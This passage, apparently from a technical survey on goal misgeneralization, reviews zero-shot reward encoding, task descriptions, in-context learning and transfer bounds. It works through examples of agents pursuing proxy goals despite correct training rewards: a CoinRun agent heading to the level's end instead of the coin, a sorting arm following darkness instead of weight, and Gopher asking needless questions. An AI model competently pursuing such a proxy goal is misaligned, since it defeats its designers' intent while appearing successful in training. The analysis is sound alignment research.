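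With CoinRun's reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, limiting regret to 1 requires an ε of about 0.0003. The quantity that F·B approximates averages 100, so the permitted error is about three parts in a million. The method can work without meeting this standard. In Ms. Pacman, a video game that the agent sees as images, Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 numbers were enough for the agent to navigate to arbitrary positions. It could also avoid forbidden positions specified only after training.

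### How limited features change the objective

When d is small, many reward functions share the same z, and the agent behaves identically for all of them. Touati and Ollivier note that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as 0.

One of their examples is a ring of positions on which an agent can step either way or stay put. Two features, the cosine and sine of the position's angle, are enough for it to reach any single position by the shortest route. If the ring has 12 positions, arranged like the hours on a clock, and there are equal rewards at 2 and 4 o'clock, the vector z is the sum of those two positions' feature vectors and points to 3 o'clock. The agent goes there and stays, although that position has no reward. If the rewards are at 3 and 9 o'clock instead, the two vectors cancel, so z is 0 and the agent has no preference.

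Touati and Ollivier saw a milder version of this in a maze. With 25 features, the agent often stopped right next to its goal.

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, derives the objective that such an agent should pursue. If the agent encodes the reward by least squares,

z = (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ · E[ r·φ ]

then, under an assumption about likely rewards discussed below, its best policy is the optimal one for the reward φ·z. This is the projection of r onto the features, the weighted sum of features that comes closest to r on the data. The agent optimizes the part of the reward that its features can express and ignores the rest.

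Suppose a CoinRun agent receives the correct reward function r, which gives a reward of 1 for the coin. The agent's only feature, φ, is 1 at the right-hand end of a level and 0 elsewhere. In the reward-labelled data, 90% of right-hand ends hold a coin. If a share p of labelled states are right-hand ends, E[φ²] is p and E[r·φ] is 0.9p, so least squares gives the feature a weight of 0.9. Coins elsewhere do not affect the weight because the feature is 0 there.

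| State | Correct reward | Reward the agent optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end with a coin | 1 | 0.9 |
| Right-hand end without a coin | 0 | 0.9 |
| Coin elsewhere | 1 | 0 |
| Anywhere else | 0 | 0 |

The agent goes to the end of every level, wherever the coin is. It would do the same if only 10% of the ends held coins, because a weight of 0.1 is still positive. Every label it received was correct, and the empty ends in the data distinguish the two goals, but the single feature cannot represent that difference. If a second feature marked the coin, least squares would give the coin a weight of 1 and the end a weight of 0.

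The average error understates this problem. If right-hand ends make up 1% of the labelled states and all the coins are there, the mean squared error is only 0.0009. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore use the largest error, adding a term of (2/(1 − γ))·max|r − φ·w| to the successor-feature bound. The largest error here is at least 0.9, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the term is at least 180. Regret in this game cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless as a limit on it, but a designer who has the reward function and the features can at least check stored states for large errors before deployment.

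A designer could create this problem while trying to be efficient. Touati and Ollivier suggest training B only on the part of the state that future rewards will depend on, and in Ms. Pacman they used the player's position. This works well for rewards that depend on position. In CoinRun, however, the z from such a B would reflect only the average reward observed at each position. F still receives the whole screen, so the agent could see the coin and dodge enemies, but z could not represent the goal of reaching the coin independently of position.

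### The assumed prior over tasks

Developers usually judge a zero-shot agent by its average return over a set of test tasks. They cannot train for that average directly because they do not know the distribution of future tasks. Ollivier shows that they can train for the average return under an assumed distribution, or prior. He proves that the best policy for a given z is the optimal policy for the prior-weighted average of all rewards that share that z.

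The least-squares result holds under a white-noise prior, in which the reward at each state is random and independent of the others. Under this prior, the average reward at right-hand ends gives no information about the reward at coins on ledges, so the expected reward at those coins is 0.

Now suppose the designer knows that only two tasks are possible, "get the coin" and "reach the end", which the same single feature encodes as 0.9 and 1. A z of 0.9 then identifies the coin task, and the best policy goes to the coin wherever it lies. The feature, the reward function and the value of z are the same as before, but the agent should now pursue a different goal because the designer's prior is different. The bias of gradient descent played a similar role in the example with coin and end features of different sizes.

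Priors that seem neutral can lead to odd features. Ollivier analyses an agent that can move to any state and stay there, with a discount factor close to 1, a single feature and a Gaussian prior over rewards, such as white noise. The optimal feature is non-zero at only two states, so the agent compares the rewards at those two and goes to the better one. With independent standard normal rewards, this earns an average of 0.56 per step, whereas the best of 1,000 states would earn about 3.24. If the prior gives nearby states similar rewards, the optimal feature still uses only two states, but they are further apart.

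Each policy also goes straight to the maximum of its average reward without hedging, even if the rewards that share its z differ greatly. Ollivier suggests penalizing variation in return across tasks or mixing different priors, for example by adding tasks that reward only a few states, though he says it is unclear how much mixing helps.

### Trade-offs between methods

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the total error of zero-shot methods into three parts: reward error from encoding the reward, inference error from finding a policy for it, and approximation error from imperfect training. They measured all three in the 104-cell grid as they increased the number of features. Besides the two methods above, they tested universal successor features, which replace the list of stored policies with one network that takes the weights w as input.

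| Method | Reward error | Inference error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with stored policies | Falls | Rises if the number of policies stays the same | Smallest of the three methods |
| Universal successor features | Falls | None | Rises |
| Forward-backward | None | Falls | Rises |

Total error was similar for all three. The reward error of forward-backward representations is listed as "none", but these agents also lose information about the reward when d is small. That loss is counted here as inference error.

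*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) presents a simpler variant called one-step forward-backward learning. It models the successor measure of the policy that collected the data and improves that policy once for each new reward. Di Ventura and colleagues report that the method performs well in practice but has no guarantee of optimality.

Suppose an agent can take a coin worth 2 now, or step towards a coin worth 10 that is one more correct move away. If the policy that generated the data makes that move only 10% of the time, the agent values the second route at 1, ignoring discounting. It therefore takes the coin worth 2, even though it has the correct reward for both coins.

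### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some tasks have no suitable reward function. Suppose a quality inspector wants the sorting arm to send each part left or right at random, with equal probability. Rewarding each placement cannot induce this behavior. If one side gives a higher reward, the best policy always chooses that side, and if both give the same reward, every policy is equally good.

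*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example with one state and two actions to show that standard forward-backward methods can miss the best policy. The paper's method handles any objective that is a differentiable function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. During training, it adds a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices, so it learns a family of random policies as well as nearly deterministic ones. After rescaling, a z of 0 gives a uniformly random policy, and policies become more deterministic as z gets longer.

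Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with exact training, some z gives a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for any such objective. Like the few-shot theorems' result about a good head, this shows only that a suitable z exists. The agent has to search for it at test time. They describe that search as generally intractable, although an approximate search worked efficiently in their experiments. The search needs no examples from the new task, but somebody still has to supply the objective.

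### Do these methods solve the problem?

These methods give control over the agent's objective if somebody can state the right reward function, the agent's data cover the relevant states, and its features can express the reward. The sorting arm could then receive "weight minus size" or its opposite and act correctly on either, which more varied training tasks alone could not achieve.

These methods assume that the reward is known instantly and exactly, which is often not the case. Ollivier says the assumption fits some tasks, such as reaching a specified goal, but not all. When the reward is uncertain, he recommends methods that keep learning from feedback. An agent given the wrong reward function will still pursue it, and this failure is reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization. For example, if a firm writes a reward for heavy parts when it means fragile ones, the arm will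 sort by weight.

Someone also has to evaluate the reward function on stored states. When the states are images, this may require a learned reward model, which Touati and Ollivier allow. If engineers train a coin detector on the original CoinRun levels, where every coin lies at the right-hand end, it may learn to detect the end of the level rather than the coin. The reward model would then reintroduce the ambiguity that the reward function was supposed to remove.

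Even with a correct reward function, the agent can fail to pursue the intended objective if the data are too narrow. The agent computes z as an average over stored states, so two rewards that agree on all those states give the same z. If no stored level has a coin away from the end, "get the coin" and "reach the end" produce identical behaviour. The exactness theorem excludes this case by requiring data that cover every state the agent can reach. Touati and Ollivier's method assumes that a good exploration method exists to collect such data.

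## When the new task is described or shown by examples

People who use a robot arm are more likely to fill in an order form, type an instruction or demonstrate the task by sorting a few parts by hand than to write a reward function. Order forms and instructions are task descriptions, which specify the task without labelled examples. A description can replace refitting if the agent learned in training how descriptions relate to heads. In the simplest case, a short calculation bounds the agent's error.

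### A shared map from descriptions to heads

Suppose each task j comes with a description c_j, a vector of k numbers, and one matrix W turns every description into the correct head:

α_j = W·c_j

The matrix W is the same for all tasks, including the new one. The agent is given the descriptions but not W, so it learns an estimate Ŵ during training. On the new task, with description c_0, it uses the head Ŵ·c_0.

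Let the features again be uncorrelated with variance 1, so that a head's excess risk is its squared distance from the correct head. Write Δ for the error Ŵ − W. The excess risk on task j is then ‖Δ·c_j‖², and the average over the t training tasks is

(1/t)·Σ_j ‖Δ·c_j‖² = ‖Δ·C^½‖², where C = (1/t)·Σ_j c_j·c_jᵀ

The norm on the right is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If C has an inverse, the error in the new head equals (Δ·C^½)·(C^−½·c_0). A matrix times a vector is never longer than the matrix's Frobenius norm times the vector's length, so

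excess risk on the new task ≤ (c_0ᵀ·C⁻¹·c_0) · (average training excess risk)

C has the same form as the matrix in the diversity theorem, with descriptions in place of heads. But this bound holds for an agent that has no labels from the new task. Training fixes a single map in advance, and the agent uses that map for every new description. A carried-over policy needs this order of quantifiers.

For the sorting arm, let the training descriptions be (1, 0) for weight and (0, 1) for size. C is then half the identity matrix, so the new description (1, −1)/√2, "weight minus size", has a factor of 2. If the average training excess risk is 0.01, the excess risk on the new task is at most 0.02, whereas reusing the weight head would give 0.59. The opposite description, (−1, 1)/√2, also has a factor of 2, so the arm can follow either rule.

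The worst case can occur. If the map's head for weight is 0.1 too high in some direction and its head for size is 0.1 too low in the same direction, each has an excess risk of 0.01. Subtracting the size head from the weight head gives an error of 0.2, and after division by √2 the excess risk is exactly 0.02.

The same inequality holds even if the learned features differ from the true ones, because the gap between the agent's prediction and the correct one on any input is still a weighted sum of the entries of c. An arm that learned rotated features also learned a map that produces rotated heads.

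The factor depends on the direction of the new description. If two training descriptions of length 1 lie 10 degrees apart, as the two heads did earlier, the factor is about 1 for a new description midway between them. It reaches the earlier figure of about 130 only for a new description at right angles to that midway direction. A designer can compute these numbers before deployment from the descriptions alone, whereas checking the diversity constant for a particular new task required labels from that task.

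### Attributes that always occur together

Now the arm has a third feature, darkness, and the order form has a third field for it. In training, every form that specifies heavy parts on the right also specifies dark parts on the right. The training descriptions are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), so the third entry always equals the first. Then a customer orders sorting by weight alone, (1, 0, 0).

The new description, (1, 0, 0), lies outside the span of the training descriptions, because the first and third entries of any weighted sum of them are equal. So C has no inverse, and no finite factor exists. If the correct map copies each field to the matching feature, all of the following maps reproduce both training tasks exactly. The last column assumes Gaussian features.

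| What the map does with the weight field | Head for the order (1, 0, 0) | Excess risk | Parts in the wrong bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by weight | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0% |
| Sorts by weight and darkness equally | (½, 0, ½) | 0.5 | 25% |
| Sorts by darkness | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 50% |
| Sorts by weight in reverse | (−1, 0, 0) | 4 | 100% |

In each row, the map treats the darkness field in whatever way makes the two fields add up to the correct head. Gradient descent starting from zero weights would reach the second row, which is the minimum-norm fit.

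An arm with the third map is a case of goal misgeneralization. It has a training excess risk of 0 and a perfect feature for weight, but when the customer orders sorting by weight, it sorts competently by darkness, which served as a proxy goal throughout training. The impossibility argument assumed that nothing the agent observes depends on the task, and a description removes that assumption. But the arm must also learn from training what the description means, and the training history is the same for every map in the table, so that history doesn't determine which map the arm has.

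Adding a few training tasks that separate the two fields restores a bound, but a weak one. If 1% of training tasks have the description (1, 0, 0) and the rest are split equally between the original two, the factor for (1, 0, 0) is 100, because all of the training error could fall on that 1%. An average training excess risk of 0.001 would then allow an excess risk of up to 0.1 on sorting by weight alone.

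### Does a more detailed description help?

A description can also fit more than one task. For example, "sort by weight" could mean putting heavy parts on the left or on the right. These two tasks share a description but need opposite heads, so the impossibility argument fully applies to them.

More detail can remove this kind of ambiguity, and natural language has an advantage over rewards here. The instruction "get the coin, wherever it is" distinguishes the coin from the end of the level, which the reward on the original CoinRun levels could not do.

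Each attribute added to a description, however, adds a dimension that the training descriptions have to span. If all descriptions have length 1, the factor for the worst new description is at least k, the number of attributes, and it equals k only if the training descriptions cover all directions equally. A form with 100 fields therefore needs at least 100 training tasks before any bound covers every possible order, and the factor is then at least 100 for some orders. Similarly, adding "wherever it is" to an instruction does not help an agent that has never seen those words in a level where they made a difference.

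An agent built on a language model is better able to distinguish "coin" from "end", because it has learned them from text in which the two words occur separately. Its actions may still not follow the words. The language-model agent described earlier kept being drawn to a useless key even though its goal was in the prompt.

*Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller, Lourie and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model acts on the details of a description. Each task is a question, such as whether visitors can hike to a waterfall at a given national park, which the model must answer for about 20 different passages. It gets credit for a task only if it does well enough across all of them. Some tasks differ by a single word, such as "canyon" instead of "waterfall", so a model that responds only to the general topic will fail one of the pair. T5, a leading model at the time, scored 12%, against an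 estimated 42% for people. Language models have improved so much since then that the score is out of date, but changing one word is still a good way to find attributes that a model has merged.

### Recognizing new classes from their attributes

Researchers have studied the step from descriptions to heads most closely in image classification. A zero-shot classifier has to recognize animals that are not in its training images, using a list of each animal's attributes, such as whether it has a tail.

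Romera-Paredes and Torr (2015), in *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning*, use the linear model above. They call a class's list of attributes its signature. They multiply each signature by a learned matrix V to get that class's head, and use the same V for new classes. Their formula for V contains the inverse of S·Sᵀ + λ·I, where the columns of S are the training signatures and S·Sᵀ is the matrix C times the number of training classes. The λ·I term keeps the sum invertible even when the training signatures do not span the attribute space, so the formula returns a head for any new signature, even one outside their span.

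Their results broadly follow the span condition:

- On a collection of scenes with 707 training classes and 102 attributes, the method improved on the best earlier one by 17%.
- On a collection of objects with only 20 training classes and 65 attributes, it failed to beat a baseline that scored 18.1%. Romera-Paredes and Torr suspect that there were too few classes for so many attributes. When they treated every training image's own attributes as a separate class, which supplied far more signatures, accuracy rose to 27.3%.
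- On a collection of animals with 40 training classes and 85 attributes, it identified 49.3% of images from ten new classes, although 40 signatures cannot span 85 dimensions.

The animal result shows that transfer can succeed without a bound. Real attributes overlap heavily, so an error in a direction that no training class tests may also matter little for the new classes.

Romera-Paredes and Torr get a guarantee from domain adaptation. They combine each image with a signature into one long input, so new signatures count as a change in the input distribution, and then apply the standard bound. If the new signatures are the same as the old ones, the distance between distributions is zero and the bound reduces to the usual guarantee for classifiers. If every new signature is at right angles to every training signature, the bound on the error rate exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. They leave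 the cases in between open. The order for sorting by weight alone is one of these cases, since (1, 0, 0) is not at right angles to (1, 0, 1) but lies outside the span.

*Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues, 2022) divides the error into two parts. The first arises because attribute detectors trained on old classes may make errors on new ones, and it can be arbitrarily large without labels from the new classes or strong assumptions. The second remains even with perfect detectors, because the description may not distinguish the classes.

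To measure the second part, they describe each class by the share of its members that have each attribute. The same description can fit classes that the attributes separate perfectly and classes that they don't separate at all. Suppose half of the parts of type A are shiny and half are round, and the same holds for type B. If A parts always have both attributes or neither, and B parts always have exactly one, counting attributes identifies every part. If parts of both types always have both or neither, any classifier using these attributes gets half the parts wrong.

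For two equally common classes, Mazzetto and colleagues prove that the lowest error rate any method can guarantee is

½ · (1 − the largest gap between the two classes in any one attribute)

If 90% of A parts and 20% of B parts are shiny, the gap is 0.7 and the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed is 15%. Classifying parts by shininess alone achieves this rate. Adding ten more attributes with gaps of 0.6 would not improve the guarantee, because they might all misclassify the same parts. Extra attributes often help in practice, but the description does not guarantee it.

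On benchmark images, standard methods' error rates could be well above this bound, probably because the detectors did not transfer perfectly. When Mazzetto and colleagues generated artificial data from the worst case that fits each description, the methods' errors came close to the bound. The bound also helped predict which new classes a method would confuse.

### Descriptions of circumstances

A description can specify a task's conditions as well as the task itself. In *A Unified Perspective on Multi-Domain and Multi-Task Learning*, Yang and Hospedales (2014) replace the matrix W with a network that turns a description into a head, and train that network together with the features. One motivating example is a sound recogniser that must work for new combinations of room and microphone.

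Whether this is possible depends on how the description encodes the combination. Take two rooms and two microphones, with training data from three of the four combinations. If each combination has its own code, the fourth is at right angles to the other three, so the training data don't constrain a linear map's output for it. If the code has separate entries for room and microphone, the fourth description is the sum of two of the training descriptions minus the third, so it lies within their span, with a factor of 9.

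The second code helps only if the effects of room and microphone are additive. If a particular microphone distorts sound only in one room, no linear map W exists, and the calculation does not apply.

Yang and Hospedales tested their network on exam grades from 69 combinations of school and year group, leaving out one combination at a time. The network's typical error (root mean square) was 10.19 points, compared with 10.35 for an ordinary regression that received the same descriptions as extra inputs. When the network could also train on grades from the left-out combination, its error fell to 9.37, so the description was useful here, but less useful than labels.

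### Predicting a controller from a description

Isele, Rostami and Eaton (2017), in *Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning for Improved Performance*, apply the idea to control. Their algorithm, TaDeLL, assumes that each task has a short hidden code s. One learned matrix turns s into the parameters of a policy, and another turns the same s into the task's description:

policy parameters = L·s, description = D·s

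For a new task, TaDeLL finds a sparse code that reproduces the description when multiplied by D, then multiplies the same code by L to get a policy. This is more flexible than a direct map from descriptions to heads, but it has a similar weakness. If two columns of D are the same and the matching columns of L differ, the same description can fit two different policies.

In one experiment, TaDeLL predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its eight joints and 24 numbers describing the arm's dimensions. After training on 200 simulated arms with ten data points each, it had a mean squared error of 0.159 on 200 new arms. Separate models, each trained on data from one new arm, had an error of 0.70. On balancing and stabilizing tasks, the policies TaDeLL predicted started out better than those of a learner that had practised on the new system. They were also good starting points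 for further training, so a description and later feedback can complement each other.

Isele and colleagues do not derive a bound on error in new tasks, and they describe the amount of data needed for one as an open problem. They cannot guarantee that training on more tasks improves zero-shot performance, although it did in their experiments. Their theory also suggests that a task description should contain at least as many numbers as the policy has parameters to identify the code as precisely as the policy would. For a large neural network, the description would be extremely long.

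The control experiments varied the machine but kept the same goal of bringing the system to a given state. A bad prediction there would cause clumsy control, which is a failure of capability. A synthetic classification test comes closer to changing the objective, because each task had its own random rule and was described by that rule's weight vector. TaDeLL classified 93.0% of examples correctly on 100 new tasks, compared with 76.2% for models trained on ten labelled examples of each task. The eight dimensions of the descriptions varied independently, so none could serve as a proxy for another.

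### Refitting inside the forward pass

When an agent's context includes solved examples, labels from the new task are available again. The network's weights stay fixed, so any refitting has to happen in the forward pass, the computation from input to output. The network learns this refitting procedure in training rather than getting it from engineers, and the procedure may work only for tasks like those in training.

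Suppose the arm was trained only to sort parts by weight or by size, and its context now shows parts sorted by weight minus size. A procedure limited to the heads for those two tasks will select the weight head, which is wrong but fits the examples better than the size head. More examples will not bring it closer to the right rule, whereas least squares, which does not restrict the head, keeps improving as the number of examples grows.

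Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the point where a network switches from the first procedure to the second. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, each on a fixed set of M linear tasks with eight features and up to 16 examples in the context. They then compared each network's predictions with those of two ideal predictors. One is optimal when the new task must be one of the M training tasks, and the other, a variant of least squares called ridge regression, is optimal when the new task can be any random vector.

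With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the first predictor, near-optimal on training tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of training tasks rose further, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more data for each task moved the network towards the predictions that would be best if only the training tasks existed, while above it, more data made the network better at new tasks. The threshold was higher for tasks with more features and for larger networks.

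Eight training tasks are normally enough to span eight dimensions, so a designer who checked only the span would have stopped thousands of tasks too early. Spanning heads are enough when an engineer supplies the refitting procedure, as in the theorem of Tripuraneni and colleagues, but here training has to produce that procedure too.

This experiment also conflicts with the assumption that the learner reaches the minimum of the training loss. The predictor that minimizes the loss here is the one that assumes the training tasks are the only ones. Raventós and colleagues point out that the networks could solve new tasks only because they did not fully minimize that loss. A more thorough optimizer might therefore have generalized worse.

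### New tasks in directions that training left out

Random training tasks point in all directions, so the new tasks in that experiment did not differ systematically from them. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a weight vector of length 1, with one weight for each of ten features. The training tasks all lay within some angle of a fixed direction, and the researchers tested each network on tasks at every angle from that direction up to its exact opposite.

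Networks trained only on rules within a given angle of a central rule did worse outside that region than inside it when the angle was less than about 120 degrees, even with 50 examples in the context. At larger angles, they did about equally well on all rules, including those nearly opposite the central one. With noisy labels, the change came at about 135 degrees. Even a narrow region spans all ten dimensions, so the span again doesn't predict where the learned procedure works.

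On tasks inside the training region, the more specialized networks beat least squares when the context was short. They needed fewer examples because they had in effect ruled out most other rules. An arm with the same bias would quickly recognize familiar orders from a short demonstration, but it would also tend to mistake an unfamiliar order for a familiar one.

The number of training tasks mattered as well as their range. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, each on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Some could not solve any new task, some could solve new tasks only within the training region, and some could solve them everywhere. The best possible predictor under the training distribution does not solve tasks outside the training region, so the third group also succeeded by departing from that optimum.

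*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) provides some theory for such results. It measures diversity using low-dimensional subspaces and shows that diverse training tasks can enable generalization to regions where the training distribution has zero density. It also finds that models first learn the structure that tasks share, and then learn the differences between tasks much faster. It reports that both findings extend to transformers such as GPT-2. "Zero density" is a weaker condition than "outside the span", because a task can be absent from training and still be a weighted sum of tasks that were present. None of these experiments contradicts the calculation for the order form, in which the weight field on its own had no support.

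### Ten examples that leave the goal open

Even a good refitting procedure can only use the distinctions that its examples contain. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an example with DeepMind's language model Gopher. Gopher had to ask the user for the values of the unknowns in expressions such as x + y − 3, then evaluate them. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknowns.

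Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, it always asked a redundant question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

The rules "ask about every unknown, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer" both fit all ten examples. They also both fit Gopher's success on expressions with one or three unknowns, so that success does not distinguish between them. Every example contained both an unknown and a question, just as weight and darkness always went together on the order form.

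A few-shot bound would not have excluded this failure. It requires the m labelled examples to come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and expressions without unknowns had zero probability in the prompt. An eleventh example with two unknowns would have been consistent with both rules. One example with no unknowns and an immediate answer would have ruled out the second rule. So would an instruction to ask only about letters, provided that Gopher had learned in training to follow such instructions.

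## Diversity conditions that bound regret without refitting

The bound for task descriptions applied to an agent without labels because it compared the errors of one fixed map on old and new tasks. A designer can ask for the same comparison for policies in general. The requirement is that every policy π that the agent might learn satisfies

regret of π on new tasks ≤ (average regret of π on training tasks)/ν + ε

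If ν is not too small and ε is close to 0, an agent that does well in training cannot do badly on a new task, which would rule out goal misgeneralization.

### Removing the refit from the definition

The diversity condition for representations, d_worst ≤ d_avg/ν + ε, contains infima over heads on both sides, because every task gets its best head. Fixing one head in advance and deleting these infima turns it into a condition on complete predictors. For agents, policies replace predictors and regret replaces excess risk. Nothing else changes:

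| | Diversity of representations | Condition without refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Must hold for | Every representation | Every policy |
| Left-hand side | Error on the new task with the best head for that task | Regret of the same policy on the new task |
| Right-hand side | Average training error with the best head for each task | Average training regret of the same policy |
| Constants | ν and ε | ν and ε |

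The infimum on the left represents the refit on the new task, so deleting it makes the condition harder to satisfy. If the coin is always at the far end in CoinRun training, a policy that runs to the end has 0 training regret. If its regret is 6.05 when the coin moves, ε must be at least 6.05 for any ν, even if the agent's features are perfect.

Deleting the infima on the right makes the condition easier to satisfy, but sometimes it then holds without giving a useful guarantee. Suppose one training task puts heavy parts on the right and the other puts heavy parts on the left. These tasks are not diverse in the original sense, because neither uses size. But any single head w has an average training excess risk of ‖w‖² + 1, and its excess risk on a new task whose head has length 1 is at most (‖w‖ + 1)², which is at most twice that average. The new condition therefore holds with ν = ½ and ε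 = 0, but the guarantee is not useful because no head gets the training average below 1.

So the condition helps only if a single policy has low regret on all the training tasks. That usually requires the policy to observe which task it is performing. The map from descriptions to heads met this requirement, and its bound was a special case of the condition, with ε = 0 and 1/ν = c_0ᵀ·C⁻¹·c_0.

In *Help Me Help You*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026) define the weak modulus of transfer, δ(x), which covers every condition of this type. It is the highest excess risk on the target among predictors whose excess risk on the source is at most x. The condition without refitting requires that δ(x) be at most x/ν + ε. They call it a tautology that a predictor with a source excess risk of x has a target excess risk of at most δ(x). The condition likewise comes close to assuming its conclusion, so its value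 depends on whether anyone can establish ν and ε before deployment.

As x shrinks to 0, δ(x) approaches the worst target result among predictors that are essentially optimal on the source. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example with two such predictors. One is nearly optimal on the target, while the other has an excess risk of at least ¼ because it relies on a spurious feature. Here ε must be at least ¼, even though a good predictor exists and training might well find it.

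In linear regression, a designer can compute ν from the inputs alone if the same weights are best in training and on new inputs. The factor 1/ν is then the largest ratio, over all weight vectors w, of the average of (w·x)² on new inputs to its average on training inputs. As with the order form, the factor is infinite if two features always occur together in training but not on new inputs.

### Transfer exponents

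The closest established notion is the transfer exponent, which Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, define for classifiers. A number ρ above 0 is a transfer exponent from a source to a target if there is a constant K such that every classifier in the class satisfies

(excess error on the target)^ρ ≤ K · (excess error on the source)

With ρ = 1, this is the condition without refitting, with 1/ν = K and ε = 0.

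In one of their examples, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct cut-off is ½. For the sorting arm, the training parts could be up to 200 millimetres wide and the new parts up to 100, with a correct cut-off at 50. A learned cut-off at 60 would put 5% of the training parts and 10% of the new parts in the wrong bin. No cut-off has an error rate on the new parts more than twice its error rate on the training parts, so the exponent is 1 and K is 2.

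Domain adaptation bounds that add a distance between source and target are weaker here than the multiplicative bound. A cut-off at 100 millimetres has an error of 25% in training and 50% on the new parts, a difference of 25 percentage points. A bound that adds the largest such difference can never guarantee an error below 25%, however much training data there is, whereas the multiplicative bound falls to 0 with the training error. The two sets of inputs also don't have to overlap. If the arm sorts by the sign of a weighted sum of features and the features of all new parts are exactly twice as large, every sign stays the same, so every head's error does too.

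The exponent exceeds 1 when training inputs are scarce where mistakes matter. Suppose the density of training widths is proportional to their distance from the correct cut-off, while the widths of the new parts are spread evenly. Moving the cut-off by a small distance then causes a training error proportional to the square of that distance and an error on the new parts proportional to the distance, so the exponent is 2. In suitable units, a training error of 0.0001 allows an error of 0.01 on the new parts.

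No fixed ν with ε = 0 covers this case, because the ratio between the errors grows without limit as the training error shrinks. A positive ε does, because the square root of x is at most x/ν + ν/4 for every x. With ν = 0.04, for example, the target error is at most 25 times the training error plus 0.01. The relation is also asymmetric, since if the two batches of parts swap roles, a low training error guarantees a low target error without any square root.

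Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that no learner can do much better than the exponent implies. Let n be the number of source examples and d the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the class of classifiers can produce. For every learner without target labels, there is a source and a target with exponent ρ for which, at the most general noise level, its excess error is at least on the order of

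(d/n)^(1/(2ρ))

with a probability of at least about 2%. Low label noise allows a faster rate. In effect, n source examples are worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples. A million training examples are then worth about a thousand labelled examples from the new task if the exponent is 2, and about a hundred if it is 3.

These results assume that the same classifier is best on both the source and the target. Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023), in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, drop that assumption. Their bound has an additional term, the target excess error of the best source classifier. If several classifiers tie for best on the source, the term uses the one with the highest target error. This term has the same role as ε, and they prove that it is unavoidable when target labels are missing or too few.

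They also show that the exponent depends on the class of classifiers as well as on the data. For two-layer networks of increasing width, they construct a source and a target for which wider networks have a smaller extra term but a larger exponent. In general, no procedure can find the best width from the data alone. In the condition without refitting, ν and ε likewise depend on the class of policies as well as on the training tasks. A designer who switches to a larger network has to establish them again, because the condition must then hold for more policies.

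### A no-free-lunch theorem for many tasks

*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) examines whether more training tasks help when the same classifier is the best available for every training task and for the target. There are N training tasks with n labelled examples each. The tasks differ in their inputs and noise, and so in their transfer exponents. The lower a task's exponent, the more the learner can learn about the target from that task's data.

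Given a ranking of the tasks by exponent and enough tasks, a simple procedure can make the expected excess error on the target as small as desired. With neither the ranking nor target labels, no learner can guarantee an expected excess error below a certain constant, however many tasks there are. In the proof, informative tasks are rare, and the other tasks have samples that look equally convincing but favour the wrong classifier. When there are enough uninformative tasks, their samples outweigh those from the informative tasks.

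The theorem requires noisy labels and few examples per task, one or two at medium noise and up to 18 at much higher noise. When noise is low, pooling all the data is close to optimal. But pooling can fail badly in other cases, even with only two tasks. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example in which pooling leaves the task with far less data with an expected excess error of at least ¼, although a learner trained on that task alone would do well.

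The condition without refitting has the same weakness because it uses the average regret over training tasks. A policy can fail on every training task that would expose its error and still have low average regret, if those tasks are a small share of the total.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyze goal misgeneralization under a change from training to deployment that they call a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are distinguishing, where C is the regret threshold and returns lie between 0 and 1. On all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so those levels provide no training signal against the proxy. The worrying case is an α near 0 and a β near 1.

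Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes expected return on the training levels. Real training only gets close to the maximum, say to within ε. (This ε is a tolerance for imperfect training, not the remainder in the diversity condition.) If α is at most ε, there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best expected return in training,
- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and
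- falls short of the best expected return in deployment by more than β·C.

The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on every level and has regret above C on each distinguishing level. It loses at most 1 on distinguishing levels and nothing on the others, so its training shortfall is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of levels. With α = 1%, β = 90% and C = 0.5, the training shortfall is at most 0.01 and the deployment shortfall is above 0.45. The theorem leaves out the algorithm's inductive bias, so it shows that such a policy is possible but not that training will find it.

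The second theorem concerns a different training objective. A program called the adversary searches for the levels on which the current policy has the highest regret, and the agent trains on them. The aim is to find the minimax regret policy, which has the smallest worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε in deployment, for any mix of levels.

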